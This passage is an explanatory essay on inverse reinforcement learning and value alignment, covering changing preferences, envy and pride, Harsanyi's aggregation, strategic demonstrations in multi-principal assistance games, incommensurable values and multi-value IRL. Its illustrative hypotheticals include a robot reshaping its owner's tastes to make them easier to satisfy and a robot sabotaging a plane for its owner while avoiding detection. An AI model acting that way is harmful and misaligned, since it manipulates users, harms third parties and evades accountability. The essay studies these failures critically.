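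A machine might also change someone's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose a robot cooks rice well and curry badly, and its owner loves curry. She gets 4 units of satisfaction a day from its curry. By her present tastes its rice is worth only 1, but after a year of eating nothing else she would come to like it and get 8. A robot that counts her satisfaction by whatever tastes she has at the time would feed her only rice. If it counted only her present tastes, it would keep cooking curry, but it would also have no reason to help her learn to enjoy opera.

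Russell called the instability of preferences "conceptually very difficult to deal with". He suggested using meta-preferences, which are preferences about which ways of changing one's preferences are acceptable. This resembles Sen's 1977 proposal that people can rank their own preference rankings. It also fits the broad definition of preferences well, since a person can rank a future in which a robot manipulated her into contentment below one in which she still has unsatisfied desires.

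Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that meta-preferences are values too, so they can conflict, and settling those conflicts takes another ranking. In practice this regress may not go far, because few people have mixed feelings about being secretly manipulated. It is a harder problem that people's preferences adapt to their circumstances, because a woman who learned not to want an education may also have learned that she shouldn't want to want one.

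People can disagree with themselves even when their tastes stay the same. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished an experiencing self, which feels each moment, from a remembering self, which mostly recalls the most intense moment and the last one. Suppose a dental treatment causes pain rated 8 for ten minutes, and the dentist can add five minutes at 4. The extra minutes raise the total pain from 80 to 100, but the average of the worst and last moments falls from 8 to 6, so the patient may remember the longer treatment as better. Russell suggested to Carroll that the remembering self may be reasonable, because a bad memory can trouble someone for years. A machine would need some way to weigh the memory against the extra pain.

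### Cruelty, envy and pride

A robot that is loyal only to its owner can harm other people even if the owner isn't cruel. In Russell's example, Harriet is due to meet the secretary-general on the evening of her anniversary dinner, so her robot arranges a malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. Russell argues that making Harriet legally liable wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot would then have a reason to avoid getting caught.

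If a person enjoys other people's suffering, a robot that serves her preferences will look for ways to cause it. Russell calls such preferences *negative altruism*. Harsanyi wanted to exclude preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Russell agrees that designers may reasonably, if cautiously, bias machines against such preferences.

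Envy and pride make this harder to do, because they are common and can coexist with kindness. Suppose Alice cares about Bob with strength $C$, but also gets $k$ for every unit by which her well-being exceeds his and loses $k$ for every unit by which it falls short. Then

$$U_A = w_A + C\,w_B + k\,(w_A - w_B) = (1 + k)\,w_A + (C - k)\,w_B$$

With $C = 0.2$ and $k = 0.3$, Bob's well-being has a weight of $-0.1$ in Alice's preferences, so she would give up a little to make him worse off. A designer who removed only her envy and pride would change that weight to $0.2$, while one who set every negative weight to zero would change it to $0$. Alice's choices about money can't show which designer is right, because they depend only on the combined weights.

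People also spend a great deal on things they value partly because others don't have them, such as medals or an expensive car, so ignoring envy and pride completely would leave out much of what people want. The same preference can also have different motives. Someone who wants her burglar in prison may want him to suffer or may want to protect her neighbours, and the designer has to decide whether the wish for him to suffer should count.

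Like Russell's suggestion of giving harmful preferences less weight, Harsanyi's exclusion depends on the designers' values. Most people would agree that machines shouldn't serve sadistic preferences, but that rule can't be justified by the idea that machines should serve whatever people prefer.

### Adding up different people's preferences

Harsanyi also proposed a way to combine the preferences that remain. He assumed that each person, and anyone acting for all of them, follows the usual axioms of rational choice. He added that if everybody is indifferent between two outcomes, the person acting for them should be too. From this he proved that the group's objective has to be a weighted sum:

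$$W = \sum_i a_i\,U_i$$

The theorem doesn't fix the weights $a_i$. Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should make them equal.

Russell points out that the theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs about the future. Suppose Alice wants to go to the cinema and thinks the chance of rain is 80%, while Bob wants to go to the beach and thinks it is 20%. A robot could promise the cinema if it rains and the beach if it doesn't. Each then expects an 80% chance of getting the outing they want, which both prefer to a coin toss. In effect, the robot gives more weight to a person's preferences when their forecast turns out to be right. If the weights start equal and it rains, Alice's share rises from 50% to 80%. Russell's slides for the Future of Life Institute credit this result to his work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai.

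Adding up utilities also requires a common scale, which observed choices don't provide. Suppose coffee is worth 2 more than tea to both Alice and Bob, but Bob chooses more carelessly, with $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 1. An observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ for both will conclude that coffee is worth only 1 more than tea to Bob. If only one cup of coffee is left, the machine will give it to Alice because she chooses more carefully.

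Economists such as Kenneth Arrow denied that comparing two people's utilities means anything. Russell suspects that people's utility scales differ, but not by very large factors. He suggests using time as a common measure, for example by asking how many extra minutes in an airport lounge someone would accept to avoid a pinprick. But five minutes may matter more to a parent with a crying baby than to someone with a good book.

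The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, who gets so much more pleasure from everything than other people do that maximising total pleasure would mean giving him nearly everything. In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell noted that even if no such monster exists, people might pretend to be one to get a larger share.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, including Russell, 2020) studies this kind of pretence in a setting where several people demonstrate what they want and a robot then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. Suppose Alice wants a window open 40% of the time and Bob wants it open 80% of the time. A robot that matches the average of their demonstrations will open it 60% of the time. If Alice keeps it shut whenever the robot is watching, the average falls to the 40% she wants.

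A theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 also applies to a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations. If people hardly care about the demonstrations themselves, a rule that picks the result without using chance can remove every incentive to mislead only by letting one person decide or by limiting the possible results to two. In a simulated grid world, a misleading demonstration served one person better than an honest one when the robot used maximum entropy IRL.

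Honest demonstrations may not be enough for a good compromise either. In this example, each person's values add up to 1:

| Outing | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Beach | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Museum | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

If both people always pick their favourite, the robot never sees anyone choose the museum, although it is by far the best outing for the two together. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot that only watches several perfect choosers and then commits to one option can keep missing the best option every round, which never happens with one perfect chooser. They also designed a method in which the robot refuses to carry out a choice that the same person has made before, so that people reveal their second and third choices.

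People have less reason to mislead a robot when their demonstrations also affect them directly. If Alice keeps the window shut to influence the robot, she has to sit in a stuffy room. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a follow-up paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that honesty is always best if people's own actions matter enough to them compared with the robot's. In a vote with three people and three options, when demonstrations had no consequences of their own, a voter could gain by misleading the robot for a third of the possible preferences. This fell to a ninth when people cared as much about their own actions as about the robot's. Everyday behaviour therefore has an advantage over surveys, where exaggerating takes no effort.

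An impartial robot might also be hard to sell. In Russell's example, Harriet comes home hungry and asks for dinner, but her robot is leaving for Somalia, where people need its help more. He concludes that a robot would need some loyalty to its owner, perhaps in proportion to what the owner paid. But robots' help would then go to people with money, which is hard to reconcile with giving everyone's preferences equal weight.

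### Values without a common scale

Some critics object to using preferences as the target at all, not only to how they are weighted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that one reward function can't represent values that have no common measure.

Harriet may be unable to rank life as a librarian above or below life as a musician. If she valued the two exactly equally, an extra £100 a year for the librarian would make her prefer that life, but most people in her position would still be undecided. A reward function can't represent this indecision because it gives each life a number, and if the numbers are equal, any improvement to one life makes it better than the other. A machine that inferred equality from her hesitation would therefore push her to become a librarian for an extra £100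 a year.

Russell's broad definition doesn't remove this difficulty, because it still assumes that Harriet can rank any two futures. He defends consistent preferences by pointing out that someone whose tastes in pizza ran in a circle would keep paying to swap and end up with the pizza she started with. This is a good argument against circular preferences, but Harriet's difficulty is that she can't rank some options, and she can refuse to pay to swap one for another. Russell also told Carroll that people rank outcomes fairly consistently in experiments, even for something as simple as money, but a common scale is easiest to find for money.

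Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those norms. Under such norms, Harriet's assistant could refuse to delay the plane because assistants may not sabotage other people's travel, even if she would gain a lot from the delay. It could also make her dinner without first comparing her hunger with everyone else's.

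Russell also sees a use for rules. Following John Stuart Mill, he compares them to the tables sailors take to sea so they don't have to calculate everything on the way, and he counts people's unhappiness at a broken rule as a real consequence. But for him a rule is justified only by how well it serves preferences. If delaying the plane did more good than harm, including the harm of breaking the rule, he would have to allow it.

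If powerful groups dominate the negotiation of norms, the role those norms define may be unfair from the start. Households in 1850, for example, had very clear norms for servants, who had little say in them. In such cases, people's preferences are useful evidence of what is wrong with the role. An assistant would also still need something like IRL, because it has to find out what its user wants before it can help her within the rules.

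### From "is" to "ought"

In an essay first published in December 2025, Spizzirri argues that IRL infers what machines ought to do from what people do without justifying the step. The philosopher David Hume observed that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to happen. A record of someone's choices is factual, so by Hume's reasoning it can't alone establish what a machine ought to do, however many choices it includes.

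Hume's point would refute anyone who claimed to derive a machine's duties from behaviour alone. Russell doesn't need that claim, because he starts from the principle that machines should realise human preferences and uses behaviour as evidence of what those preferences are. Spizzirri expects this reply and answers that it only moves the gap between facts and duties, since treating values as a utility function is itself a moral commitment. That is true, but any proposal for what machines should do needs some moral premise. Russell's premise still has to hold up in cases of adaptive preferences, cruelty and lives that nobody can rank, and Hume's point doesn't settle whether it does.

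The essay combines Hume's point with two others: that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued, and that capable machines change the world in ways that make old definitions inadequate. For example, designers may define consent as explicit approval, and an assistant may then win its users' trust so thoroughly that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri calls the combination the *specification trap* because the usual remedy for each problem relies on something that another problem rules out. He doesn't claim to prove that every possible remedy fails.

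Spizzirri argues that designers fall into the trap when they stop a machine's account of values from changing. This criticism applies less to assistance games than to a frozen reward model, because a machine in an assistance game keeps learning. Spizzirri calls this a genuine improvement, but he objects that the machine still assumes a person has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. When Harriet chooses a career, for example, the machine could go on asking forever which life she ranks higher without considering that she ranks neither above the other. Spizzirri would rather build machines whose values develop through continuing interaction with people, but he admits that nobody knows whether this is possible.

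### Learning several values at once

Some researchers have kept IRL but given up the single reward. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a list of rewards, one for each value. Designers name the values in advance. The program then learns what each value means in practice, such as which actions count as safe, and how much weight each agent gives to it:

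$$R_{\text{agent}}(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + w_2 R_2(s,a) + \dots + w_k R_k(s,a)$$

Two drivers can agree about which roads are safe and disagree about how much safety matters. Engineers would miss the agreement if they inferred a single reward for each driver, and they would miss the disagreement if they inferred one reward for both. With separate weights, they can see where people differ before deciding how to combine them.

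Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The meaning of the values was especially hard to learn in the firefighter simulation. In the driving simulation, the values were correlated, which made their weights harder to learn. If the fastest roads are also the safest, for example, an observer can't tell from a driver's choices whether she cares about speed or safety.

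Using weights also assumes that each agent will trade one value for another at a fixed rate, which Berlin denied. Some ordinary preferences don't fit this assumption. Suppose one route scores 1 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety, and a third scores 0.45 for both. A driver who wants a reasonable amount of each will take the third. But if the two weights add up to 1, the third route is always worth 0.45, and the better of the other two is worth at least 0.5. No choice of weights makes her route the best, so the program would have to treat her preference for balance as a mistake.
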